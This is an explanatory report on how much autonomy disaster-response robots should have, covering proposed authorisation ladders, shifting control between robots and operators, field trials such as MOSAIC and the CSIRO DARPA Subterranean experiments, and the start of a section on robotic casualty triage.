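Two recent proposals set limits before any mission begins. The first, from September 2026, is Autonomous Robotics Compliance, or ARC, by Eide and Holt of the company Wybe Labs. Its premise is that being able to do something does not give a robot permission to do it. A laboratory first tests the AI model on physical safety, and an independent body then tests the whole robot. Finally, a named person authorises one robot to do one kind of task at one site. The same robot could therefore be allowed to do more in a warehouse than in a care home.

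| Level | How the robot works | Limit set by contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | A person operates it remotely | None |
| A1 | It helps a person carry out a task | Highest level for clinical acts on the body |
| A2 | It does a task under supervision | Highest level for physical assistance, with live supervision |
| A3 | It works by itself under set conditions | No physical assistance or clinical acts |
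| A4 | It has more freedom, still within limits | No physical assistance or clinical acts |
| A5 | It works with no supervision or limits | No route to authorisation at all |

A robot moves to a higher level by building a record under supervision. Eide and Holt give figures for moving from A2 to A3 in a place like a care home, where the robot works near people without handling them. It needs at least 400 supervised hours at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400. It must also score at least 98% on its fallback procedure, which consists of securing anything it is holding, announcing its status, withdrawing, notifying the responsible person and waiting. An unresolved near miss or injury blocks promotion. Higher levels require a stronger record. After promotion, a near miss or minor injury suspends the permission, and an injury that needs treatment revokes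 it.

Eide and Holt present these numbers as unvalidated proposals. The contact limits are based on a 2022 study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which is weak support for a claim about what robots cannot reliably do.

ARC was designed around care and logistics, and it fits rescue awkwardly. A robot that drags a casualty clear could go no higher than A2, and one that applies a tourniquet no higher than A1. But the contact limits would not restrict a robot that declares a room empty, even though a wrong report may cause the worst harm in a search. The 400-hour requirement is also a problem, because every collapsed building is a new site. Read strictly, it would keep rescue robots at A2 permanently unless authorities accepted hours from training grounds.

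### Limits based on consequences

Angelidis and colleagues published the second proposal in October 2026. It covers software that turns satellite images into maps during emergencies. Rescue teams follow these maps, so a wrong one can send help to the wrong place. Each level in the proposal is named after the role left to the person.

| Rung | What the software does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
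| L1, operator | Finds images and answers simple queries | It declares when no suitable image exists |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a map that an analyst edits | Accurate drafts that show where they are uncertain |
| L3, consultant | Runs several steps, with checkpoints | Repeated success on past disasters, and useful refusals |
| L4, approver | Prepares a finished map for approval | Agreement with analysts in live events, and claims that others can re-run and check |
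| L5, observer | Acts without approval | Continuous monitoring, and low-consequence tasks only |

Getting a task right repeatedly is harder than getting it right once. Angelidis and colleagues measure the chance that several independent attempts at the same task are all correct. If software gets a task right in nine runs out of ten, the chance that five of those ten runs, picked at random, are all correct is 50%.

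The testing goes in stages, and the emergency service sets the pass marks. Developers start with benchmarks that include unanswerable questions. They then replay past emergencies and compare the software's maps with the ones analysts delivered at the time. Next, the software maps live events, but nobody releases the maps. After that, its maps go through the normal quality checks. The software may do low-consequence tasks without approval only after all these stages, and it loses that permission if its performance drifts.

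Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current software qualifies for only the two lowest levels, partly because evidence is missing. Of the twelve benchmarks they examined, only one included repeated runs, and none tested whether the software's confidence matched its accuracy.

Sorting tasks by consequence suits rescue better than sorting them by physical contact, because a robot's report that a room is empty would then need approval even though the robot touched nobody. It is hard to tell which tasks have low consequences. Angelidis and colleagues give the example of screening out cloudy images. This is usually harmless, but discarding the only picture of a cut-off village can have serious consequences for the people there.

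### People who die waiting

Requiring a human decision can also kill people. Systematic triage can cut deaths in mass-casualty incidents by 20 to 30%, according to *Unmanned aerial vehicles in prehospital emergency care*. If a robot could sort casualties an hour before the first medic arrived, a service that forbade this would share responsibility for the deaths in that hour. Trials in which nobody uses the results do similar harm, because a correct map can't help anyone until it is released. These deaths are easy to overlook because an inquiry is much more likely to examine a robot's mistake than a death the robot might have prevented.

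Supporters of human decisions can answer that most of the benefit of using robots does not require letting them decide. A robot can find casualties, measure their breathing and propose an order of treatment, and a medic far from the site can confirm it. The objection then applies mainly when nobody can be contacted, or when there are more decisions than people to make them.

They can also point out that some errors are worse than others. Angelidis and colleagues argue that software which declines a request causes a delay of minutes, while a confident wrong map can lead to deaths. This argument works for maps, but someone bleeding heavily may not have minutes. It is more convincing for particular reports. A robot could report without asking that it has found someone, because a mistake would usually mean a wasted trip, whereas a mistaken report that nobody is there could leave a victim behind.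 Even wasted trips matter when crews are scarce, so this freedom would have to depend on the rate of false alarms.

The hardest case is a casualty whom only an out-of-contact robot can reach. Supporters who worry about error can compare the robot's tested record with the likely result of waiting, and let the robot act if its record is better. Those who worry about value judgements can accept a rule that people approved before the mission. Those who think rescuers owe victims a human decision-maker have more trouble. They could say that the commander who sends the robot in, knowing it will lose contact, makes the decision and owes the family an explanation. But the commander decides before anyone knows who the victims are, so they cannot tell a family why the robot chose someone else over their relative.

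## The case for shifting control between robot and operator

Some robotics researchers prefer variable autonomy, which lets control shift between robot and operator as conditions change. People who want robots to act without approval and people who want a human decision both tend to set the level of human control before the mission starts. These researchers think that is too early, because the best level depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how thick the smoke is on the second floor or how busy the operator will be. Crews already shift control informally. The German team, for example, steered its drone into the Berlin factory by hand but let it take the panoramas alone.

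### How control changes hands

Suppose a tracked robot is driving itself along a smoky corridor while its operator watches. The smoke thickens, and the robot's estimate of its position becomes unreliable. Once the likely error passes a limit the designers set, the software slows the robot and alerts the operator, who checks the map and accepts control. When the smoke clears, the operator can return control to the robot.

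Loss of confidence is only one possible trigger, and each trigger can move control in either direction.

| Trigger | Reason to give the operator control | Reason to give the robot control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Someone is lying near the robot's path | The corridor is empty |
| Reversibility | The next movement could bring down rubble | The robot can back out the way it came |
| Confidence | The software cannot tell a coat from a casualty | The sensors agree with the map |
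| Link quality | Video is clear and commands arrive at once | Video freezes and commands arrive late |
| Operator load | The operator is free to concentrate | The operator is talking to a medic |

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), a paper on robots that take apart car batteries, also lists the mission phase and the robot's condition.

Triggers for shifting control can conflict. If a robot reaches a casualty just as its radio signal weakens, the risk is a reason for a person to take over, and the weak link is a reason for the robot to carry on. Designers have to decide beforehand which reason takes priority, or make the robot stop. Variable autonomy therefore still needs people to set rules in advance about when control should shift.

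Designers also have to choose who can start a change of control. In human-initiative systems only the operator can, which is simple but relies on a busy person noticing that something is wrong. In mixed-initiative systems the software can too, and it may take control from the operator as well as offer it. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) adds that designers must specify which parts of the robot's behaviour can be transferred. An operator might take over the arm, for instance, while the robot keeps its own balance.

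In the corridor, the operator taking over needs to know where the robot is, what it was about to do, why it requested the handover and how soon somebody has to act. Methnani and colleagues warn that too much data can leave the operator with a worse grasp of the situation. They also point out that the person must be capable, available and authorised to take over, and may not respond at all. Every request therefore needs a default action, such as stopping. Even an operator who responds promptly may respond badly, because people can lose track of the situation after watching for a long time.

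### What constant driving costs the operator

One reason to share control is that operating a robot without any autonomous help is exhausting. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022), in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, report on a five-day exercise in which they trained as operators with KHG, an emergency service that the German nuclear industry founded in 1977. KHG had a response team on call around the clock and had trained about 140 people from service companies to support it. Its fleet included small inspection robots and heavy vehicles, many of them with radiation shielding. People drove all of them remotely, and none of the equipment had autonomous capabilities.

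The trainees worked from a truck with filtered air. Their main robot, Telemax, had wheels, retractable flippers, four cameras and a jointed arm. A small camera robot followed it to give a view from outside. The trainees first practised driving Telemax in an open area. For a warm-up mission, they drove it out of a cluttered warehouse and into a dimly lit gazebo, where they used its gripper to build a slide from six small wooden pieces and roll a steel ball down it.

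The main mission simulated work in a contaminated room at a nuclear plant. The operator had to hook the door handle with a wire loop on the robot's arm and reverse the whole robot to pull the door open. After climbing a ramp, the robot had to find an object the size of an AA battery, put it in a shielded container, close the lid and leave. Three operators averaged about 65 minutes. Two of them needed directions from a team member standing near the robot as a safety spotter. In a real accident, radiation might keep the spotter away.

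Chiou and colleagues concluded that performance suffered mainly because of the demands on the operators' attention. Narrow, unsteady camera views made it hard to see, and the operators had to work out what was around the robot while steering it and controlling its arm. As they tired, they made many unnecessary movements. Better cameras and maps would help operators see, but they would still have to control every movement by hand. The researchers proposed gradually adding autonomous functions, such as help with grasping or driving through safe areas, while leaving the operator able to take over. Professional operators at KHG told them informally that they also favoured a gradual approach.

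The exercise is good evidence that teleoperation is hard for trainees. It is weaker evidence for variable autonomy, because nobody repeated the mission with autonomous functions switched on, and the trainees included researchers who already worked on variable autonomy.

It also describes KHG as it was in 2022. More recent nuclear research still includes direct human control. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), operators guided a simulated drone and ground robot through a nuclear accident to shut off a radiation source and retrieve a rescue dummy. But a simulation is not evidence of what nuclear operators have adopted.

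### One operator, several robots

If robots can do the routine work, one operator should be able to supervise several of them. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system intended to make this possible and a field trial in a Swiss quarry used as a stand-in for the Moon.

The operator can intervene at three levels. At the mission level, the operator marks objectives on a shared map and sets priorities, while the robots choose which objectives to pursue. This resembles directed autonomy, which the Australian research agency CSIRO has tried with search robots. At the task level, the operator changes what one robot is doing, for example by sending it to a particular place. At the driver level, the operator steers a robot by hand.

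Each robot chooses an objective by scoring all the available ones. The score is a reward for the type of job, which depends on the robot's equipment, minus penalties for distance and battery use. If another robot has registered a higher score for the same objective, the robot leaves it alone. The score measures how well a job suits a robot but doesn't include how important the job is. In a rescue, a robot that chose rooms this way could pick the nearest one over a distant one where someone had heard shouting, unless the operator stepped in. Something similar happened in the quarry, where the wheeled robot favoured nearby targets because the team had set a high penalty for long drives after it slipped on earlier days.

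The robots regularly waited for a person before taking a measurement. When a robot reached a rock or a patch of ground, it suspended its mission and sent a picture to a second desk, where a scientist picked the exact spot to measure. The operator then adjusted the arm's target position, and the robot resumed its mission once it had this information. The team also designed software to pick out promising rocks for the operator to confirm. *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue robots, similarly asks the operator to confirm a possible victim.

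Only one robot had the rock-finding software, and water damage disabled it before the final run in February 2025. The other four worked for 40 minutes on snow and wet soil. They completed 14 of 17 attempted measurements, the 82.3% success rate that Oberacker and colleagues report. The team identified 18 of the site's 32 targets and measured seven.

The robots had an "autonomy ratio" of 86%, meaning that manual driving and troubleshooting made up only 14% of the time included in the calculation. This figure makes the robots look more autonomous than they were, because it counts planning time as autonomous work and excludes idle time. The robots spent 37.8% of the mission not working on any objective, excluding the wheeled robot, whose software recorded its activity incorrectly.

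The operator was busy for 78.2% of the run, with 31.4% spent driving, 27.3% monitoring and 19.5% troubleshooting. Much of this work came from faults. One walking robot could not run its autonomous software at first and was used as a mobile camera, and without the rock finder the operator had to enter targets by hand.

On average, each robot needed manual driving for 8.45% of the mission. At that rate, driving ten robots would take about 85% of one person's time, before any monitoring or repairs. Oberacker and colleagues recommend adding a dedicated driver and hope to run about ten robots with two or three operators. Variable autonomy seems to let one person handle more robots, but far fewer than the autonomy ratio suggests.

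The team's ability to carry on after losing a robot would be valuable in a disaster, but the quarry was much easier to work in than a collapsed building. The working area was only about 60 by 40 metres, a single Wi-Fi access point could serve the whole team, and a failed measurement harmed nobody.

### Mistakes that people can still correct

MOSAIC's robots waited for the operator where the software was least capable. Rescue robots should also wait where a mistake would be hardest to correct, even if the software is good. International guidance from 2026 on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, similarly matches human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. It also allows people to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Requiring approval for everything would encourage operators to approve actions without thinking, a problem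 Albrecht and colleagues warn about.

Supervision is enough when a robot is mapping an empty corridor, because if it draws a wall in the wrong place, it can drive back and measure again. But if a crew is about to use the map to find its way out through smoke, there may be no time to correct it, so someone should check the route first.

Wrongly marking a room as searched can delay the rescue of someone inside by hours, and deleting the mark later does not recover that time. Whether the mark is reversible in practice therefore depends on whether someone is likely to discover the error in time. The robot could record by itself which parts of the room its sensors covered and what they detected, and a person could then decide whether that was enough to call the room searched. A planned second visit would make the mark more reversible and so reduce the need for approval.

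Moving debris near someone can do permanent harm within a second. An operator should approve the plan and then watch the movement, or control the arm directly. A stop button is not enough by itself, because stopping with a beam half lifted may be as dangerous as continuing. The plan has to include positions where the robot can safely pause.

The principle helps least when waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example if the person under the beam is running out of air. Rescuers then have to compare the person's chances of survival with and without waiting.

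### Horses and search dogs

Robin Murphy, a disaster-robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, compares sharing control with a robot to riding a horse (Demaitre, 2021, *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*). The rider gives a direction and trusts the horse to place its feet and notice things on its own. In the same article, she says responders do not want full autonomy in the first phase of a rescue, "if ever", because they want to look for victims and damage in real time. She says they also want robots that are easier to use.

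The comparison to a horse and rider suits walking and balancing, which a robot can manage without knowing the mission's purpose. It fits remote operation less well, because a rider feels a stumble at once, while a robot's operator may have only a narrow, delayed picture.

Search dogs are a closer match because they contribute to the search itself. For *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search & Rescue Robots?*, Mott and Williams interviewed three volunteer handlers. The handlers mostly follow the dog, because it can smell what they cannot. They take over when the dog does not understand something, such as lightning, a helicopter or a change in the team's plan. Control in these teams depends on who knows more about the problem at hand.

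Handlers learn when to trust a dog through practice searches in which neither the trainee nor the tester knows where the missing person is. They also learn that scent rises on a hot day and is harder to follow in dry air, so a good handler trusts the same dog more on a cool night. Mott and Williams suggest that robots should likewise show operators how smoke, dust or poor light affects their sensors. One handler had seen drones impress people in demonstrations and then fail on real searches, which is a good reason to train crews on blind searches as well.

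The handlers also had to persuade the people in command. One of them, whom Mott and Williams call Paul, radioed at two in the morning that he was 98% sure his dog was on the trail. Command did not believe him and, citing safety, ordered him back. The missing woman had gone the way the dog was heading, and she died before anyone found her. Paul thought commanders would not question a robot "for a second", but trusting a robot without question would also be a mistake.

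Three interviews cannot show how often dogs are right, and handlers may best remember the times others wrongly doubted them. But Paul's story shows that a good arrangement between handler and dog is not enough if the commander cannot judge their evidence.

### When operator and software both take control

The main objection to variable autonomy is that an operator may not know who or what is controlling the robot, or may have to fight the software for control. Paul, by contrast, knew that command had overruled him.

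In Chiou and colleagues' 2021 work on mixed-initiative control, software compared the robot's motion with what a route planner would have done and switched control when the difference grew too large. An operator who stopped to inspect something could therefore appear to be failing. The software would take over and drive on, the operator would take control back, and the cycle would repeat. Operators became confused about what they should do. Even so, in simulation the system did better than one in which only the operator could switch control.

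One reply is to give the software more information about the operator. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) added a webcam and a second program to the earlier system. The webcam tracked the direction of the operator's head, so that the software could take over if the operator looked away while driving. The program estimated where the operator was trying to go, so that the software would not take control from an operator who was exploring.

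Thirteen people used each system to drive a robot through a simulated disaster site while solving puzzles about rotated shapes. The new system cut the average number of conflicts per run from 9.9 to 4.8, by the experimenters' count. Collisions fell from 1.23 per run to 0.23. Completion times and overall workload did not differ significantly.

The improvement is large, but runs with the new system lasted about four and a half minutes, so roughly one conflict a minute remained. The participants came from a university and were not professional operators. The system also used prior knowledge of the area to estimate the operator's intentions, and rescuers may not have that knowledge in a collapsed building. A webcam can detect whether an operator is facing the screen, but not whether they understand it.

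Other designers try to prevent conflicts by requiring agreement. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a manufacturing system in which control moves only if the other side consents, and another in which operator and software negotiate and make concessions over time. Either approach could be too slow when a robot is sliding towards a hole.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a method for calculating the best moment to switch control between operator and robot. The method assigns a penalty to each possible outcome and uses the operator's past interventions to estimate how likely another one is. In a test of keeping a four-rotor drone at the right height, it resulted in a lower penalty than leaving either the person or the software in control throughout. Penalties are easy to set for height errors, but in a rescue someone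 would have to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as missing a casualty.

A service should test whether people understand who did what, whichever design it uses. Verhagen (2024) proposes such a test for firefighting teams. It combines measurements of people's responses during and after simulated missions with follow-up interviews about the reasons for those responses.

The simplest solution is to let only the operator change the level of control, while the robot can still ask for help. This prevents a struggle over control, but an overloaded operator, like the trainees at KHG, gets no relief unless they remember to ask for it. MOSAIC has a partial remedy. When someone is driving the robot by hand, the software can stop it from walking into an obstacle but cannot start a movement. The operator still decides where the robot goes, and the software catches some of a tired driver's mistakes.

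## Does an operator improve a robot search team?

An operator who can redirect search robots tends to help them find more, mostly by freeing stuck robots and sending them to places they have missed. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, measured the difference by sending robots round the same courses with and without a person directing them. They took the task from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

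### The Subterranean Challenge

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge was a competition for robots that explore and search underground. Eight teams reached its final in September 2021, in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course that combined tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. In its *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), DARPA gave rescue from a collapsed mine and a search for injured cavers as examples of the work it had in mind. It warned teams to expect darkness, smoke, mud, moving walls and passages only about a metre high or wide.

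The robots looked for ten types of hidden object, including ropes, helmets, mobile phones, gas and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team earned one point for reporting the right type of object within five metres of its true position. The 60-minute prize run had 40 objects and allowed each team 45 reports, so a team that found every object could make at most five incorrect reports.

One person per team, the human supervisor, could command the robots and see their maps and images. Up to four colleagues could repair robots and change batteries at the entrance but were not allowed to see what the robots had found. DARPA permitted teleoperation but doubted that it would work over such poor radio links.

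One team with only four months to prepare relied on teleoperation in an earlier round, and its operator could move only one robot at a time. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, describe how the operator drove a robot in until the video failed, backed it into radio range and left it there as a relay, then drove the next robot further in.

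DARPA also held a virtual contest, in which software had to search simulated courses with no human input. Comparing scores from the two contests would not show how much a supervisor adds, because the robots and courses also differed.

### Setting priorities instead of steering

Kottege's team, led by Australia's CSIRO, found 23 of the 40 objects and tied with CERBERUS for the top score. CERBERUS won on a tie-break, and *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) covers its victory. The CSIRO robots worked mainly under directed autonomy, in which they chose their own actions while the operator set priorities.

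The ground robots shared a map and treated each boundary between known and unknown ground as a possible task. They bid for these tasks, much as the robots in the Swiss quarry did, and a nearby robot usually won. Two robots deep underground could keep dividing the work even when neither could contact the operator.

The team had also tried basing the bids on how much new space a robot would probably see. The robots then tended to abandon narrow tunnels for large open areas, although the narrow places often mattered most. Kottege and colleagues went back to giving every exploration task the same reward, so that a robot's bid depended only on how hard the place was to reach.

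As in the quarry, the bids did not account for how important a place was, so the operator had to intervene. The operator could mark a region on the map and change the priority of every task inside it, or of every task beyond a junction, even when nobody knew what lay there. Suppose the value of a task halves with each minute of travel. A side room one minute away then keeps half its value, and a tunnel three minutes away keeps an eighth, so a robot will pick the room unless the operator makes the tunnel more than four times as important. The operator didn't have to choose a route or a robot, but could still assign a task, set a waypoint or drive a robot by hand.

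### Four runs in the Queensland caves

When DARPA cancelled its cave round because of Covid-19, the CSIRO team staged its own in natural caves at Chillagoe in Queensland. Robinson and colleagues, six of whom had worked on the team's entry, later analysed four of its 60-minute runs. The robots travelled 2,425 metres in total. The team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects, four in each run. Ground robots detected 14 of the 16, and the operator found the other two by inspecting the map.

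Operators drove the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in the four hours, always to get them to a new area. Sending robots to new areas led to two more detections, a useful gain on a total of 16, but every run had an operator, so nobody knows what the robots would have found alone. Because the operators were so lightly involved, Robinson and colleagues thought the robots might manage without them and designed an experiment to find out.

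### Twelve missions in pairs

The experiment consisted of twelve 30-minute missions at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. With the cave runs, Robinson and colleagues report 16 missions totalling 10 hours. Over three days the researchers used fences, barriers and barrels to lay out three courses with ramps, stairs, loose ground and dead ends. Each course had 16 hidden objects, including a mannequin. Most missions used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot, and one pair of missions added a second Spot.

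Both operators were experts with about 100 hours' experience of the system. Each first ran a mission with full control over the robots. In a second mission on the same course, he launched the robots and watched them search, but could not redirect them, even if one was stuck. Safety observers followed the robots in both missions and could trigger an emergency stop.

In the second condition, which Robinson and colleagues call full autonomy, the robots moved on their own. An operator still checked each detection and decided whether to submit it, because the software raised too many false alarms to report by itself. Unlike when he was in control, he could not correct a wrong label or position. The experiment therefore measures what a person adds by directing robots and correcting their reports, and provides little evidence about robots that nobody checks.

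| Course and operator | Objects found, operator in control | Objects found, robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

The teams with an operator in control found 94% of the objects, and the robots exploring alone found 82%. Robinson and colleagues report that the robots alone found 81 objects, but their mission records add up to 79 within the time limit. The higher figure seems to include two objects that came in after the limit.

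Seven of the 11 extra objects came from a single pair of missions. In operator 1's autonomous mission on the second course, where an added obstacle had left a narrow gap, a robot got through the gap but then stopped because the software had not generated a new task on the far side. The operator thought that driving it a little further, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have solved the problem. But on the same course, operator 2's robots found 14 objects on their own, as many as they had found when he directed them. Luck could therefore change an autonomous team's score by as much as an operator did. Without operator 1's two missions on that course, the totals are 76 objects out of 80 with an operator and 72 without.

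Three of the six pairs were tied, and Robinson and colleagues conclude that robots perform about equally well with or without an operator when the terrain is easy and the layout predictable. Tied teams could still differ in speed. On the first course, operator 1's team took 18 and a half minutes to detect 15 objects, while the robots alone took more than 27. On the third course, the robots alone detected all 16 objects nearly four minutes sooner than operator 2's team.

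The teams found the mannequin in all twelve missions, so operators helped only in finding ropes, helmets and other equipment. The mannequin may have been too easy to find, since the robots detected it within six minutes every time.

Teams with an operator covered about 11% more ground than teams without one (17,714 square metres against 15,937). Their robots also travelled about 14% further, but distance is a less useful measure because it includes ground already searched. Teams with an operator made their first detection after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for teams without one.

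The safety result is much weaker. Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events with an operator in control (one per 563 minutes of robot time) and three without (one per 371 minutes). Five events cannot split more evenly than that, so these figures are no reason to think the operators made the robots safer. Operators can also cause accidents. One operator described an earlier cave run in which he and a colleague took over because they did not trust the software, then rolled robots over and damaged them.

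### Why the operators intervened

The operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission on average. The robots worked under directed autonomy for 70% of mission time and without direction for another 12%.

Operators often stepped in to save time. The software needed time to plan and slowed the robot down in tight spaces, whereas a person with a good radio link could drive at full speed. Operators also intervened when they had information the robots lacked. Late in one mission, an operator realised that his team had missed a branch of the course and hurried a robot over to it. In another mission, robots exploring alone spent their time on small corners and left part of a tunnel unsearched. Open ground outdoors was also a problem, because the software treated it as a huge unexplored area and kept trying to explore it.

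Operators sometimes intervened to protect the robots. One operator knew that a Spot could catch its foot between the large rocks in one part of the course, a hazard the robot's map was too coarse to show. During an autonomous mission, when he could not intervene, he watched a Spot walk into grass and fall. He said he would have steered it away.

Other interventions had less to do with the robots. One operator said he felt like intervening more because he was in a bad mood, and another mentioned panic as time ran out. The operators also thought some of their hints had been unnecessary. After watching the robots work alone, they trusted them more and expected to intervene less.

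Knowing when to intervene was hard because the robots did not always indicate that they had a problem. One operator could discover a motor fault only by checking on the robot and noticing that it had not moved. He wanted the robots to send alerts when they needed help, as they do in some forms of variable autonomy. An operator who gets an alert when a robot is stuck can leave the other robots alone and spend more time on their reports.

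### Slower answers to the robots' reports

Operators checked reports more slowly when they also directed the robots. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots explored alone. They took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. They rated directing the robots as significantly more demanding, and one said that he could do nothing else once he picked up the joystick.

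The order of the missions probably exaggerates the delay. Each operator directed the robots first, so when he watched them explore alone, he already knew where many of the objects were. Robinson and colleagues also point out that quick checking was not part of the operators' usual routine.

In the first mission, however, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, and the operator looked at seven other detections, all ropes, helmets or backpacks, before reaching it at 10 minutes 58 seconds. He submitted it almost three minutes later. The delay did not lower his score, because a survivor and a rope are each worth one point in the contest, but a bleeding casualty might not have survived it.

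In the mission records for the six pairs, robots with an operator detected the mannequin after an average of 3 minutes 12 seconds, almost a minute sooner than robots alone. But a person first looked at the detection slightly later with an operator (6 minutes 13 seconds) than without one (5 minutes 56 seconds). The first mission accounts for much of this, and with so few missions the averages are rough. Still, finding a casualty sooner is of little use if the report waits in a queue. A rescue service could easily reduce this risk by having the software put possible people at the top of the list.

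Robinson and colleagues suggest giving each operator fewer robots, or letting the operator stop directing them and concentrate on reports. Kottege and colleagues cite an analysis of the DARPA final that likewise called the supervisor both an enabler of the mission and its weak link.

### Missed victims and false alarms

The number of reports an operator has to check depends largely on the detection software's confidence threshold. The software gives each shape a confidence score and reports those that score above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more real objects but produces more false alarms. The CSIRO team accepted many false alarms because its detector had to work in unfamiliar places, where a higher threshold would have missed too many objects.

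Suppose robots searching an office block photograph 10 trapped people and 2,000 other objects, such as coats and bags. An operator who never makes a mistake takes 30 seconds to check each report and has half an hour, so they can check 60 reports.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People detected | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 10 (0.5% of the harmless shapes) | 100 (5% of the harmless shapes) |
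| Time needed to check every report | 8 minutes | About 55 minutes |
| People confirmed in 30 minutes, reports in random order | 6 | About 5 |
| People confirmed in 30 minutes, most confident reports first | 6 | About 7 |

The robots detect three more people with the low threshold than with the high one, but if the reports come in random order, the operator confirms fewer people in the half-hour. If the operator checks the reports with the highest confidence first, the low threshold is the better choice. A second operator would help more, because two operators could check all 109 reports in time and confirm all nine people.

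Removing duplicates also shortens the queue. In an earlier DARPA round, the CSIRO robots stopped tracking an object if they had not detected it for 30 seconds or had moved more than 30 metres away, so they reported it again when they came back. For the final, Kottege and colleagues had the robots record finds on the shared map, so the software could recognise objects that any robot had already reported. A robot also sent a new picture once it was at least a metre closer to the object, because some correct detections had been too small or dark for the operator to confirm.

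DARPA limited the number of reports to discourage false ones. In a rescue, missing someone is usually worse than making a wasted trip, so the threshold for reporting a possible person should be lower than for other objects, as long as someone can check the extra reports.

The contest also did not ask teams to declare any area empty. A team that finds 94% of the objects still misses about one in sixteen. On the second Brisbane course, no mission found one particular helmet within the half-hour, with or without an operator in control. A commander should not take a lack of detections as proof that nobody is there.

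### How far the result reaches

The experiment was unusually realistic in that it used real robots on rough ground, where they fell over and got caught on things. But CSIRO was testing its own system at its own site, with two operators who knew the system thoroughly and may have guessed from past exercises where objects would be. A firefighter who uses the robots twice a year would probably direct them less well and might trust them at the wrong moments.

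The test conditions also made the operators' job easier. The researchers had placed radio relays around the course beforehand, so operators could usually reach the robots. In a collapsed building, a robot may have to act on its own when it is out of radio range. Safety observers also relieved some of the operators' worry, and one operator said he would have been more stressed without them.

A mannequin in the open is also easier to find than a real victim, who may be under rubble or covered in dust, and whose faint voice may be the best clue to their position. An operator could be more valuable in these conditions, because a person can recognise a hint that the software was not built to detect, but could also be slower, because unclear images take longer to judge.

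Six pairs of missions are too few to measure the operator's advantage reliably. The reason for the advantage is more convincing than its measured size, because the operators could often say what a robot had failed to do and how they would have corrected it. The software dates from about 2022, and developers may since have fixed some of these faults. For example, a robot that notices it has stopped making progress would need an operator's help less often.

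### A simulator study from 2026

Researchers are still studying what operators contribute. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for observing operators in search and rescue and testing software that infers what they intend.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compares human and autonomous exploration more directly. Participants with different levels of experience intervened in a robot's exploration, and a simulation then calculated how much more area the robot would cover. Intervention generally increased coverage in three of the four scenarios, and experienced operators achieved the most coverage. Intermediate operators did better than the autonomous robot at first but then levelled off, and some novices made the robot do worse than it would have alone.

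In the remaining scenario, the autonomous robot did better than the people. Until late in the mission, it met no serious difficulty and an operator had little to correct. It then chose a longer tunnel it had already been through over a shorter unexplored one.

These results fit the Brisbane pattern, in which people helped most when a robot was in difficulty. They cannot show whether the operator's advantage has shrunk since 2022, because the robots, tasks and measures all differed. To measure that, someone would have to run old and new software on the same courses with equally skilled operators.

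The results for novices matter most to a fire service deciding whether to put a person in charge of its robots. An untrained operator may interrupt a robot that is doing well, so training has to cover when to leave the robots alone as well as how to drive them. The Brisbane operators found it useful to watch the robots complete a course without help, and one recommended that new operators start this way.

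## Can machines decide which casualties come first?

Software can sort casualties into rough groups from a few metres away without anyone confirming its answers, but published results do not yet show that it does this as well as a medic. The best evidence comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest that ran from November 2023 to November 2026. Unlike in DARPA's underground contest, the robots searched only for people and had to report how badly hurt each one was.

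Several of the simulated scenes were battlefields, but DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) also cover civilian emergencies, such as a building collapse in an earthquake.

### How triage works

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment when there are too few responders for all of them. Many US ambulance crews use a method called START, short for simple triage and rapid treatment. A responder first asks everyone who can walk to move to one side. The responder then checks whether each remaining person is breathing and how fast, feels for a pulse and asks the person to follow a simple command. Each check should take about a minute.

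Two medics who spent a minute assessing each of fifty casualties would need 25 minutes, not counting the time to find people, and someone who is bleeding heavily may die in about five. Robots could help by looking at many casualties at once and directing the medics to the worst injuries.

DARPA asked the robots for a similar first sorting, into five groups:

| Group | What it means | Signs |
|---|---|---|
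| Urgent, bleeding | Needs treatment within 5 minutes | Active external bleeding, or blood on at least four parts of the body |
| Urgent, airway | Needs treatment within 10 minutes | Gasping, wheezing, or more than 35 breaths a minute |
| Non-urgent, walking | Should survive at least 25 minutes untreated | Stands or walks, or can do so when asked |
| Non-urgent, not walking | Should survive at least 25 minutes untreated | Cannot walk, but has none of the urgent signs |
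| Deceased | No signs of life | No detectable vital signs, speech or movement |

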